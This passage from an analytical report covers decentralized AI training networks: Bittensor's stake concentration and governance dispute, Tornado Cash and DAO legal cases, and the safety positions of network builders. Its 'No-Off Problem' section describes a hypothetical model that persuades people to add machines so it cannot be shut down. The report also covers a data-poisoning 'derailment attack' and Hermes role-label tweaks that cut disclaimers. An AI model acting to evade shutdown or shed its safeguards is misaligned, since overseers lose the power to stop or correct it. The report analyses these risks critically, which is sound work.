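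Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralized training protocol in 2025, and none of these runs is fully decentralized either. Covenant-72B removed the whitelist but kept a single validator. In its September 2026 run, Pluralis let participants' machines pass work directly to one another instead of through the company's own trainers. Both are advances, but an organization still sets up each run and decides how it proceeds.

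### Stake and rewards on Bittensor

Bittensor has by far the best data on how stake and income are distributed, because its blockchain records both for every participant. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) uses daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which runs a competing decentralized AI network, but anyone can check the public records they used.

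The blockchain gives more weight to scores from validators with more stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. The average Gini coefficient was 0.98 for stake and 0.76 for rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake.

These figures probably exaggerate the concentration. Some subnets in the study have more than 10,000 wallets, but a subnet has room for only 64 validators and 192 miners at a time, according to the Swiss crypto site CVJ.CH. Lui and Sun seem to have counted everyone who took part over nearly two years, including many who had left or held almost nothing. Such wallets raise the Gini coefficient, as the 95 empty accounts did in the example. Some validators also have large stakes because many smaller holders have lent them tokens. Even so, a handful of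 wallets could control scoring in many subnets, and that result does not depend on how many small wallets the study included.

Lui and Sun also found that rewards on Bittensor were much more closely correlated with stake than with performance. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 among validators and 0.50 to 0.80 among miners, where 1 would mean that the two rose exactly in step. The correlation between miners' rewards and their trust scores, which reflect how far validators agree about their work, was only 0.10 to 0.30.

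One proposed remedy is to ignore any stake above the 88th percentile, so that it would take more wallets to form a majority. A large holder could try to get around the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets.

The study's data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided the split. Since February 2025, it has depended on which subnet tokens people buy, which gives ordinary holders more influence. Nobody has repeated the study under the new rules.

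### Who can change Bittensor's software

TAO holders can influence where new tokens go, but they can't vote on software upgrades. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) states that the network has no on-chain voting. Three Opentensor Foundation employees, known as the Triumvirate, share sudo, the master key for upgrades. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* adds that any two of them can approve an upgrade or pause the chain, and that the foundation has not disclosed their names. The Nakamoto coefficient for upgrades is 2 if they act independently and 1 if the foundation can tell them what to do.

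A single organization, the Rao Foundation, runs the approved machines that add blocks to Bittensor's chain, an arrangement called proof of authority. Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026, but Blockworks lists him as a core developer at the Rao Foundation.

Under the rules in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), upgrades also needed approval, at least on paper, from more than half of a Senate made up of the validators with the most stake. The developers have since removed the Senate from the software, so the Triumvirate can now approve upgrades alone.

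The keyholders have used this power often. Bittensor's *Releases* (2026) lists upgrades between July and October 2026 that changed how the network divides new tokens among subnets, set new conditions for taking over a subnet, and let subnet owners keep up to a third of their subnet's rewards. The code is public, and since July anyone has been able to check that an upgrade matches it, but outsiders can't block an upgrade.

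On 2 July 2024 the foundation stopped the chain within 35 minutes of the start of a theft. Thieves had planted a malicious version of Bittensor's software on PyPI, a site for downloading Python packages, and used it to steal about $8 million from users' wallets. The theft began at 7:06 p.m. UTC, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and by 7:41 it had put the validators behind a firewall, which halted all transactions.

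The halt probably saved users money. A network with hundreds of independent validators would have struggled to respond within fifteen minutes. But an organization that can stop all transactions in response to a theft can also stop them for other reasons.

### Covenant AI's exit

Control of Bittensor became a public dispute on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. A month earlier, Bittensor had had its greatest success with Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI had trained on one of its three subnets. The result helped set off a 90% rise in the price of TAO. In his statement, reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie" and said Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he chose.

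Dare made four specific accusations:

1. Steeves had suspended the payment of new tokens to Covenant's subnets.
2. He had taken away the team's power to moderate its own community channels.
3. He had declared its subnet infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone.
4. He had put economic pressure on the company through large, visible token sales during their disagreements.

Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he could not suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running and were destroying almost all their rewards, and that this reduced the subnets' share of new TAO as any holder's sales would. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting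 posts, which he said contained honest criticism, but denied removing him as a moderator. He said he did not know what the accusation about infrastructure meant.

The two accounts of the payments conflict less than they appear to. Under Bittensor's rules, a large holder who sells a subnet's tokens reduces the subnet's income. Steeves may have cut the company's funding this way without using any special privilege, because a founder with large holdings has more influence than an ordinary investor. By his own account, he could also overrule a subnet's team on moderation in its own channel.

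Steeves did not answer the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. Outsiders can't check that claim while the Triumvirate's members are anonymous, but the documentation confirms the broader complaint that a few people at one foundation can change the network without a vote.

Many people in the community were angry at Dare. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) traced two transfers showing that he had sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. Miners and investors who had backed his subnets had no warning and lost heavily. The owner of another subnet, known as Fish, said Steeves had built the first versions of two of Covenant's subnets, given Dare one of them free, found him developers and once paid him a Christmas bonus of 2,000 TAO. Fish thought Steeves's sale of about 5% of his holdings was an absurd reason to leave. Steeves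 had also worked closely with Covenant and co-authored the 2025 paper on the scoring system that Covenant-72B used.

Dare's sale is a good reason to doubt his motives, but it doesn't change who holds Bittensor's keys. If he believed the network was a fraud, it made sense to sell, but he could have warned his backers first. His departure also exposed a weakness in his own part of the system, where each subnet has an owner and three subnets lost their operators because he left.

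TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, and later to about $262. Subnet tokens lost more than $300 million in value, according to TAO Daily. Two weeks after the exit, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) put the price of TAO at about $242, though other events may have contributed to the later fall.

### Governance changes since the exit

Steeves responded with a plan to make subnet ownership depend on commitment. Under the conviction mechanism, which he presented in mid-April, holders lock up a subnet's tokens and gradually gain a claim to own it. As Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains, takeovers became possible in July for subnets more than a year old. For tokens that a holder locks indefinitely, the claim grows roughly as follows:

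conviction after t days = locked tokens × (1 − e^(−t/43))

At first, ownership could change once all holders' combined conviction passed 10% of the subnet's tokens. Since August, a single account has had to reach 18%. A challenger who locked 20% of the tokens would reach 18% in about 99 days, and one who locked 36% would take about 30. The current owner has an advantage because conviction on locks credited to the owner's account counts at once.

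If Dare had locked his tokens, the mechanism would have let Covenant's investors see him unlocking them before he sold. It also gives investors a way to replace an owner who leaves. But it favours people with enough money to buy and lock a large share. Manifold Labs, which runs a subnet, predicted in *Conviction Will Be Quiet* that there would be few takeovers, because most subnets would have too few locked tokens.

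Conviction doesn't affect the master key. A separate plan for the key, which Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out, would work like this:

1. A member of a selected group of up to 20 people proposes a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must approve.
3. Up to 32 other voters, drawn from the leading subnet owners and the largest stakers, have one to two days to review the change.
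4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of these reviewers, or 17 out of 32, vote against it.

Two people could therefore still change the network if the reviewers did nothing. Replacing any of the three Triumvirate members would also require approval from two members. The arrangement would still be a real improvement, because the reviewers could block changes they opposed.

The plan is behind schedule. In May, Steeves, known online as Const, promised chain governance "this summer", according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Bittensor's list of upgrades up to October does not include chain governance. The roadmap Steeves published in June aims for full decentralization by about December 2027.

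### Whether early centralization is a stage

Steeves admits that Bittensor is not decentralized in the way Bitcoin is. In TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he argues that a network that decentralizes too early gets stuck with a mediocre design, and points out that Bitcoin's inventor controlled it for its first two and a half years. Central control does let a small team fix mistakes quickly, and the 2024 theft showed the need for quick fixes.

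Bittensor has already taken much longer. It launched in January 2021, so it would be almost seven years old at the December 2027 target. TAO is worth more than $2 billion, so the people who now control the network have a lot to lose by giving up that control.

Some evidence supports Steeves. Lui and Sun measured concentration by summing the squares of everyone's shares, and found that it was lower in older and larger subnets. But it stopped falling after about six months, at a level equivalent to about 12 equal holders. They were also comparing old subnets with new ones, and badly concentrated subnets may have failed before they grew old. The 2025 change to how new TAO is divided is better evidence, because a small group gave up a power it had been using. The removal of the Senate is evidence against him.

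Bittensor's own roadmap calls for the Opentensor Foundation to hand over block production, operation of the master key, and governance. Steeves's claim would be much more credible if independent validators produced the blocks, the Triumvirate gave up sole use of its key, and the foundation publicly named the people who held it. It would be more credible still if the reviewers voted down a change that Steeves wanted.

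The same argument applies to the other projects to varying degrees. Pluralis has moved some coordination from its own machines to its contributors' machines. As of March 2026, Nous had not yet opened the Consilience run to everyone. Prime Intellect became more centralized when it trained INTELLECT-3 in one datacenter.

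## Whether governments can act against decentralized networks

A government that wanted to stop a decentralized AI network could start by targeting the people who hold its keys, admit its members or own its biggest machines. The best evidence on how far this would work comes from crypto, where governments have acted against software that runs without its makers and organizations that have no head office. Much of that software is smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run as written whenever someone calls them. Many of the organizations are DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations), groups that govern a project through token votes and smart contracts.

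### How Tornado Cash hid payments

Ethereum's blockchain shows every payment to everyone. It lists addresses and not names, but anyone who links a name to an address can trace much of that person's other spending. Tornado Cash, which Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers put on Ethereum in 2019, broke the trail by mixing people's money. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains the process:

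1. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a smart contract that holds a pool of deposits of that size.
2. The user receives a secret password.
3. Later, the user presents the password and names a new address.
4. The contract checks the password and sends 100 ether to the new address.

Outsiders can see the deposits and the withdrawals but can't match them. If five people have each put 100 ether in the pool, a guess about who made a withdrawal has a one in five chance of being right. With a thousand people, the chance falls to one in a thousand. Each withdrawal also has a small network fee, and a user who paid it from an old address would reveal the link, so third parties called relayers paid the fee and kept a cut of the withdrawal.

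At first the developers could change the pool contracts. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power over at least twenty contracts in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. They then set up a DAO with its own token, TORN. Holders who locked up their tokens could vote on new projects and optional features and could collect fees from relayers, but no vote could alter the pools.

### What the sanctions stopped

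On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer whose users included North Korean hackers. The sanctions listed its website and 37 smart contracts, and in November the office issued a new order covering 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could still study the code, but they needed a licence to withdraw money from the pools.

Companies reacted within days. The website went offline, the code-sharing site GitHub closed the developers' accounts, and Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, froze the tokens held at the listed addresses. At one point in late 2022, more than half of new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that left out payments involving those addresses.

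Use of the pools fell steeply, then partly recovered over the next two years. The pools never closed, because a user needed only one block from a block producer who did not filter transactions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if three-quarters of all blocks excluded a payment, it would still go through after four blocks on average, or about 48 seconds. In 2026 Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, said that people were still using the contracts, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) from the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Pertsev.

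Willett pointed out that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. But the sanctions probably did hurt them indirectly by frightening away law-abiding users, because a pool with fewer users gives everyone in it less privacy, including thieves.

### Why an appeals court rejected the sanctions

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without drawing the attention of Russian hackers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour.

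The 1977 emergency-powers law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The government had to show that Tornado Cash was such a person, that its contracts were property, and that it had an interest in them. The court decided only whether the contracts were property. Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owners can keep other people out. He concluded that the contracts were not property because nobody can keep anyone out of the pools.

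The lower court had compared the smart contracts to a vending machine, which offers a deal to whoever puts in money. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it, but nobody can unplug the pools. He also rejected the argument that the pools were legal contracts, which require at least two parties, or services, which require human effort.

The ruling covers only the contracts that nobody can change, and Willett noted that the developers could disconnect the others if they chose to obey sanctions. The users had also made a free-speech claim, but they lost it in the lower court and did not appeal, so the ruling does not address whether code is speech. Willett acknowledged the drawbacks of putting uncontrollable technology beyond the reach of sanctions but left any change in the law to Congress.

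The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 OFAC (2025) removed all of Tornado Cash, including its website, from the sanctions list, but kept the co-founder Semenov on it. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the department presented the removal as discretionary, so it did not concede that it lacked the power to sanction Tornado Cash.

### The cases against the developers

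*The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the ruling left prosecutors' powers largely untouched. All three founders of Tornado Cash have faced charges.

| Founder | Country prosecuting | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alexey Pertsev | Netherlands | Convicted of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced to 64 months; released in early 2025 to prepare his appeal, which his supporters hope to see heard in 2027 |
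| Roman Storm | United States | Convicted in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business; jury deadlocked on laundering and sanctions charges |
| Roman Semenov | United States | Indicted in 2023; still under sanctions, with an address in Dubai |

The Dutch court and the Fifth Circuit drew almost opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody could change the Tornado Cash contracts. Pertsev argued that this left him unable to prevent abuse. The Dutch court's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, says that a developer who wanted to be able to act against abuse should have built in a way to do so. The judges traced $1.2 billion to 36 thefts, and $2.2 billion by a looser test. They also found that Pertsev had discussed the thefts in chat groups and kept developing the software. According to heise's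 *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*, they held that turning Tornado Cash into a DAO did not change his responsibility.

In the United States, giving up control of the contracts put them outside the sanctions law, while in the Netherlands the decision to give up control counted against Pertsev. De Boer objects that this could make him responsible forever for what strangers do with code he can't alter. She has a point about the years after 2020, but the conviction also rests on the work he kept doing until his arrest in 2022.

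Pertsev's appeal may depend on the role of the website. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) reports an attendee's account of a preliminary hearing. Prosecutors said that most users reached the pools through the website, which the developers could change, although anyone could bypass it. The defence replied that the evidence consisted of 123 records from one relayer in one week.

In Storm's case too, the dispute is over what he did after writing the code. At a hearing in New York on 9 April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be one, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). The government says Storm kept updating the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that hackers used it. His lawyers say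 that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* (2026) reports that the judge did not rule that day. Prosecutors had asked to retry him in October on the two charges the jury couldn't agree on.

Governments can also prosecute operators who hide their names. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov for running Bitcoin Fog, an older cryptocurrency mixer. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

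### Ooki DAO and the liability of voters

Ooki DAO shows what can happen when a company tries to escape regulation by handing its business to its users. The company, bZeroX, ran software that let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money, but it had not registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a DAO. According to the CFTC, Kistner had told the community that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders would be unable to do anything because they had given everything away.

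In September 2022 the company and its founders, Bean and Kistner, settled with the CFTC for $250,000. On the same day the agency sued the Ooki DAO, which had no office or officers. It served the lawsuit through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Crypto groups told the court that this was not a valid way to serve a lawsuit and that a DAO was software and could not be sued. Judge William Orrick disagreed and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association under California law. He also had the agency serve Bean and Kistner because they held tokens.

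Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment. It imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned the DAO from trading and registering, and ordered its website shut down. The order covered the companies that provided the site's hosting and domain name. Because no one contested the facts, the judgment is a weaker precedent than a ruling after a trial. It also penalized the DAO and did not make any particular voter pay.

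The CFTC went further and treated everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member of the association, and members can be personally liable for its debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because she thought this would punish people for taking part in governance. Under the CFTC's theory, if a network were training a dangerous model, token holders who voted on whether to stop it would take a legal risk that those who ignored the vote would not.

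### Investors as partners in Lido

Judges have also applied old partnership law to DAOs. Under California law, people who carry on a business together for profit form a partnership even if they never meant to, and each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. In 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let a suit proceed on this basis over a theft from the software that became Ooki.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* extended the idea to venture capital firms in November 2024. Lido pools people's ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought its token on an exchange, lost money, and sued, alleging that the token was an unregistered security. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Samuels had plausibly alleged a partnership whose members included Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. He dismissed the claims against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had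 said too little about what it did. The ruling let the suit go ahead against the other three firms but did not decide whether they were liable.

Three of the four, Paradigm, Robot Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, have led funding rounds for Nous Research or Gensyn. Owning shares in a company doesn't make an investor liable for its debts, but holding a network's tokens and helping to run it might. A plaintiff with a large claim would sue these firms before trying to find individuals who had lent the network a graphics card.

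DAOs can avoid this problem by registering. Wyoming, for example, created a legal form in 2024 that protects a DAO's members from liability for its debts, but to get this protection, the DAO must become an organization that a court can easily find.

### New protections for developers

The Trump administration has been friendlier to crypto developers. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop targeting mixers for what their users did. After the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, said that writing code without bad intent was not a crime. He also said the department would bring no new cases over truly decentralized software that only automates payments between users, Crypto Valley Journal reports. The department's New York office nevertheless kept pursuing Storm.

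Such a policy is weak protection, because the next administration can drop it and it does not bind state or foreign prosecutors. A statute would last longer. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act. One part of it would stop the government from treating developers as money transmitters if they never control customers' money.

None of this would help an AI network much. Money-transmission rules apply to it only where it moves money, and a law about them doesn't affect export controls or AI safety rules. Most of the networks would also have trouble meeting Galeotti's test for true decentralization.

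### Where the law could reach an AI network

Current AI laws impose few duties on these projects, since even the largest decentralized run used far less compute than the level at which the heaviest duties begin. Sanctions are a more immediate risk. The Covenant-72B training run was open to anyone with suitable machines and paid participants in tokens, so its organizers could not easily tell whether they were paying someone on a sanctions list. If a government had grounds to act, it could start in at least five places.

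The most obvious target for a government is the company organizing the network. Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research have named founders and investors. An order to Pluralis would have ended its 8-billion-parameter run, because the company ran the first and last stages of the model and the server that let people join. A letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline could reach any of these companies just as quickly. Governments can also argue, as Storm's prosecutors do, that an organizer did more than write code. Covenant-72B's organizers adjusted its training while it ran, so they could hardly claim that the software ran on its own.

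A foundation can be just as exposed to government action. The Opentensor Foundation's employees hold Bittensor's master key, and the foundation has already halted the chain once. By the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, Bittensor differs from the Tornado Cash pools because its operators can change it and switch it off. Dutch prosecutors would ask why the operators had not used that power. The foundation's rule that keyholders stay anonymous would slow an investigation, but the foundation itself is easy to find. If it closed, miners could copy the code and start a new chain, though they would have to persuade investors to buy a new token.

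A government could also act against the token. Regulators can press exchanges to delist TAO and can halt sales of funds that hold it. Contributors would still receive tokens, but these would probably be worth less. If delisting halved the price from its September level, the network's subsidy would fall from about $953,000 a day to $476,500. A training run the size of Covenant-72B could continue, since it needs roughly $37,500 a day in rewards, or 8% of the reduced subsidy. A run with 21 times as many chips, enough to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in the same time, would need about $790,000 a day, which the whole subsidy could cover at the September price but not at half of it.

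The owners of large GPU servers are the fourth target. Machines like those that trained Covenant-72B usually sit in datacenters whose operators have business addresses and, often, customers' payment details. Pluralis's home users would be harder to find and less appealing to prosecute, but each contributes much less compute.

The last point where a government could act is the site that hosts the finished model, such as Hugging Face. A company that removed a model would be doing what GitHub did in 2022, when it took down the Tornado Cash code. GitHub restored the code the next month, after OFAC explained that the sanctions did not forbid publishing it. By then people had copied it elsewhere.

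### Why training is easier to stop than a mixer

The Tornado Cash pools need no upkeep, because users pay for their own transactions and Ethereum's machines run the code along with everything else on the blockchain. Training a model, by contrast, needs a particular group of expensive machines to work together for weeks. Covenant-72B's twenty participants would have needed about 68 days to process its 1.1 trillion tokens if all of them had taken part in every round. With the actual average of about 17 per round, the run would have needed about 80 days.

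That gives officials time to act, and partial enforcement would work much better than it did on Ethereum. Losing three-quarters of the block producers delays a Tornado Cash user by 36 seconds. If a government removed half of Covenant-72B's participants on day 40 and nobody replaced them, the remaining 40 days of work would take 80, extending the run to four months. Removing three-quarters of them would extend it to more than six months. By then, a better free model would probably have come out.

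The property ruling would not help the hosts. Willett said nobody could own the pools or switch them off, but every GPU has an owner who can switch it off. It is also unclear whether free speech protections would help. The encryption cases of the 1990s treated publishing source code as expression, and that argument is strong for a paper or a program that explains how to train over the internet, but renting out a server is commerce. A host might argue that restricting a model's training restricts speech because the model produces text, but a court could uphold a rule aimed at chips for reasons unrelated to the content of the model's output.

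These arguments assume that the hosts live where the government or its allies can reach them. Dutch and American authorities each arrested a founder of Tornado Cash, but the last listed address of a third founder, Semenov, is in Dubai. A network could recruit mainly in countries that refuse to cooperate, and its token payments would attract replacements for machines it lost. It would have fewer hosts to choose from, though, because American export rules limit the sale of the best chips to some of those countries. A government acting alone could probably delay such a run and raise its cost, but could not count on ending it.

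### After the model is finished

Governments lose this advantage once a project publishes its weights, because the copies are as hard to withdraw as the pool contracts. Covenant-72B has already outlasted its developer's break with the network that trained it. Officials could still press the companies that supply hardware for running a model on a large scale. But American sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and publishers of weights would probably try to claim that exemption.

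A hidden model of the kind Pluralis wants would remain easier to stop. Suppose 56 machines hold a model in seven stages, with eight copies of each stage. The model fails if all eight copies of any stage are lost. If a government shut down half of the machines at random, the chance of failure would be about 3%. The chance would rise to 72% if it shut down 80% of them, and to 98% if it shut down 90%. The network could reassign surviving machines to replace lost copies, as long as at least one copy of each stage was left. But a government that learned which eight machines held one stage could stop the model by shutting down only those eight.

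## Safety positions and model release practices

If governments can't count on stopping a decentralized training run or recalling a published model, safety depends more on whether the networks build safe models. Long argues that a network would be safer overall than a company, although he concedes that it would introduce a new danger.

### Decentralized frontier risk

Long uses "decentralized frontier risk" for the dangers of the most capable models when a network trains and governs them. They include both misuse and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. He expects a network to reduce these dangers in several ways:

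1. Less racing: the largest models would need everyone's hardware, so cooperating would pay better than hurrying to beat a rival.
2. Public training: the network would publish its methods, its data and every later change, so outsiders could look for harmful behaviour that someone had planted or overlooked.
3. Collective control: nobody would hold the complete weights, so anyone who wanted to change the model would need the network's agreement.

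The claim that decentralization would reduce racing assumes that one network would dominate. Competing networks would have the same reasons to hurry as competing companies, and 0G Labs already disputes Covenant AI's claim to the largest decentralized training run. Tokens add to the pressure to hurry, because a Bittensor subnet that attracts more buyers for its token receives more of the newly issued TAO.

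Publishing a model's training data makes the model easier to investigate, but it doesn't make the model safe. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading without a break would need more than 6,000 years to read them all. Researchers would have to search the text with software, which finds only what they think to look for.

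A model can also pick up a dangerous skill that nobody planned. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot AI's newest Kimi model became steadily better at breaking into software during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in its general data and security tasks among its reinforcement-learning exercises, and learned how strong the skill was by testing the model. A network that published its whole recipe would still need someone to run and pay for such tests, and someone with the authority to act on the results. Long's claim that public training removes this "entire risk category" is therefore too strong.

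Collective control works only while the weights stay hidden. Pluralis's researchers proposed a defence that makes copying a model expensive but not impossible, and anyone who succeeded could remove the safeguards in private. Hiding the weights would also shut out safety researchers who need to modify a model to test it. The people voting on changes would earn money from the model, so they would have a reason to approve a change that weakened a safeguard but brought in customers.

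### The No-Off Problem

If a company's model turns out to be dangerous, a few people can cut the power to its servers. A model spread across a network keeps running after some machines are shut down, as long as the rest hold all its parts. Kryś and colleagues note that a peer-to-peer network can reorganize itself when a machine fails and accept a replacement without anyone's approval. Designers want this so that contributors can come and go, but it would also help the network recover from an attempt to shut it down.

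Long considers the No-Off Problem the most serious long-term risk of his approach. In his scenario, a model becomes able to influence people to add machines to the network, which it could do without being self-aware. It might behave this way because attempts to align it failed or because its trainers wanted it to. All the contributors would have to withdraw their machines within a short time to stop it.

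Rewards make this harder. Suppose 1,000 contributors share $20,000 a day, or $20 each. If one contributor leaves, they give up $20 and barely affect the model, because 999 others carry on. If 900 leave because they think the model is dangerous, the remaining 100 earn $200 each. A network that divides a fixed sum therefore pays people more to stay as others leave, and the higher pay attracts newcomers who don't share the worry. Bittensor works this way, creating 3,600 TAO a day however many miners share them. Long points out that both groups would have to turn down the money.

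He suggests one emergency measure, which he calls a model derailment attack. A government could repeatedly join a network that checked only a sample of the work and submit bad updates until the training failed. If the network checked 5% of updates and took a $1,000 deposit each time it found a bad one, each bad update would cost the attacker about $50 on average, and a thousand would cost $50,000. A government could easily afford that, and so could a rival company that wanted to sabotage the run.

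A network that could check every update efficiently would defeat the attack. Long says the only option left might then be physical, such as disrupting communication lines. The networks need efficient, reliable checking to pay strangers without being cheated, so progress on their main technical problem would make the No-Off Problem worse. Derailment would not work on a finished model anyway, because running a model does not change its weights.

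Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that people in decentralized AI recognized the problem but had no clear solution. They add that the problem becomes more serious with AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. Even Buterin's emergency switch for AI chips would not cover the home computers that some networks run on.

Operators can still shut down today's networks. Pluralis could have stopped its 8-billion-parameter run by shutting down its own machines, and the Opentensor Foundation has already halted Bittensor once. They have this power because the projects have not yet achieved the decentralization they promise. A project that kept it for safety would have to decide who held it, and would be giving them the kind of control the movement was founded to avoid.

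Long concludes that the overall risk would still fall, but he does not quantify the risks added or removed. The benefits he cites mostly concern harms that people could notice and correct, such as a biased model or a reckless company, whereas a model that nobody could stop might do permanent damage. His conclusion is reasonable for someone who thinks such a model very unlikely, but much harder to accept for someone who puts the chance at several per cent.

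### What the groups publish and what they restrict

Decentralized models are still too weak for the No-Off Problem to be urgent. For now, the groups affect safety mainly through what they release and how they test it. The table contrasts their choices and includes Moonshot, a conventional company, for comparison.

| Choice | One approach | A contrasting approach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Prime Intellect and Covenant AI let anyone download INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B | Pluralis wants nobody to be able to obtain a whole model |
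| Training data | EleutherAI published the text that it used in its 2025 filtering experiments | EleutherAI withheld the collection of text that it had filtered out |
| Licence | Covenant-72B has an Apache licence, a permissive software licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro has Moonshot's own licence, with conditions for large businesses |
| Testing before release | Nous Research measured how often Hermes 4 refuses requests | Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack software |
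| Rules on misuse | BigScience restricts how people may use BLOOM through its licence | Pluralis would require the network's approval for changes to a model |

An organization made or proposed each of these choices, even where strangers supplied the hardware. Covenant-72B's contributors did not vote on its licence. Organizations therefore still make the decisions that matter most for safety, even when training is distributed.

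BigScience's approach relies on the law. A company with a reputation and money to lose has good reason to obey a licence, but someone planning an attack does not, and BigScience can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. Moonshot's conditions mainly protect its business. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model. A company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and the largest products must display the model's name.

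### Hermes and the refusal of requests

Nous Research calls its Hermes models "neutrally-aligned". *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes, with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Nous made them by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 192 Nvidia B200 chips, using conventional methods rather than its decentralized network.

The team complains that large commercial models often add disclaimers or change the subject even when a request is obviously fictional. Its test, RefusalBench, has 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse, and Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each answer is a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except that models earn points for refusing prompts about harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm.

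| Model, as tested in 2025 | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model | 5.6 |

Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7, and the Hermes version scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering. This shows how easily a new developer can change the behaviour of an open model. The further training took 71,616 GPU-hours, which would cost about $286,000 at $4 an hour. The 14-billion-parameter Hermes model scored 74.3, compared with 42.2 for the original Qwen3 model of that size, and its further training would have cost about $18,000 at the same rate.

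Users can change Hermes's behaviour even more easily. Chat programs label the model's turn "assistant" in the text they send it. When Teknium and colleagues changed this label to "me" and added suitable instructions, Hermes often took on a first-person character and gave fewer disclaimers. They count this flexibility as a strength, but it also means that the behaviour users get may differ from what a developer tested.

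RefusalBench measures a model's willingness to answer, so it would count useless instructions for a weapon the same way as instructions that worked. The report's other tests cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reading and writing, but not practical help with weapons or hacking. Nous therefore published a model more willing to answer without showing what harm that could cause. The extra danger was probably small, though, because Hermes inherited most of its knowledge from models that were already public.

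The three reversed categories also make the word "neutral" harder to apply. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Nous decided which requests a model should refuse, but it chose a different set. More importantly, anyone who disagrees with Nous's choices can download the weights and change what the model refuses.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data

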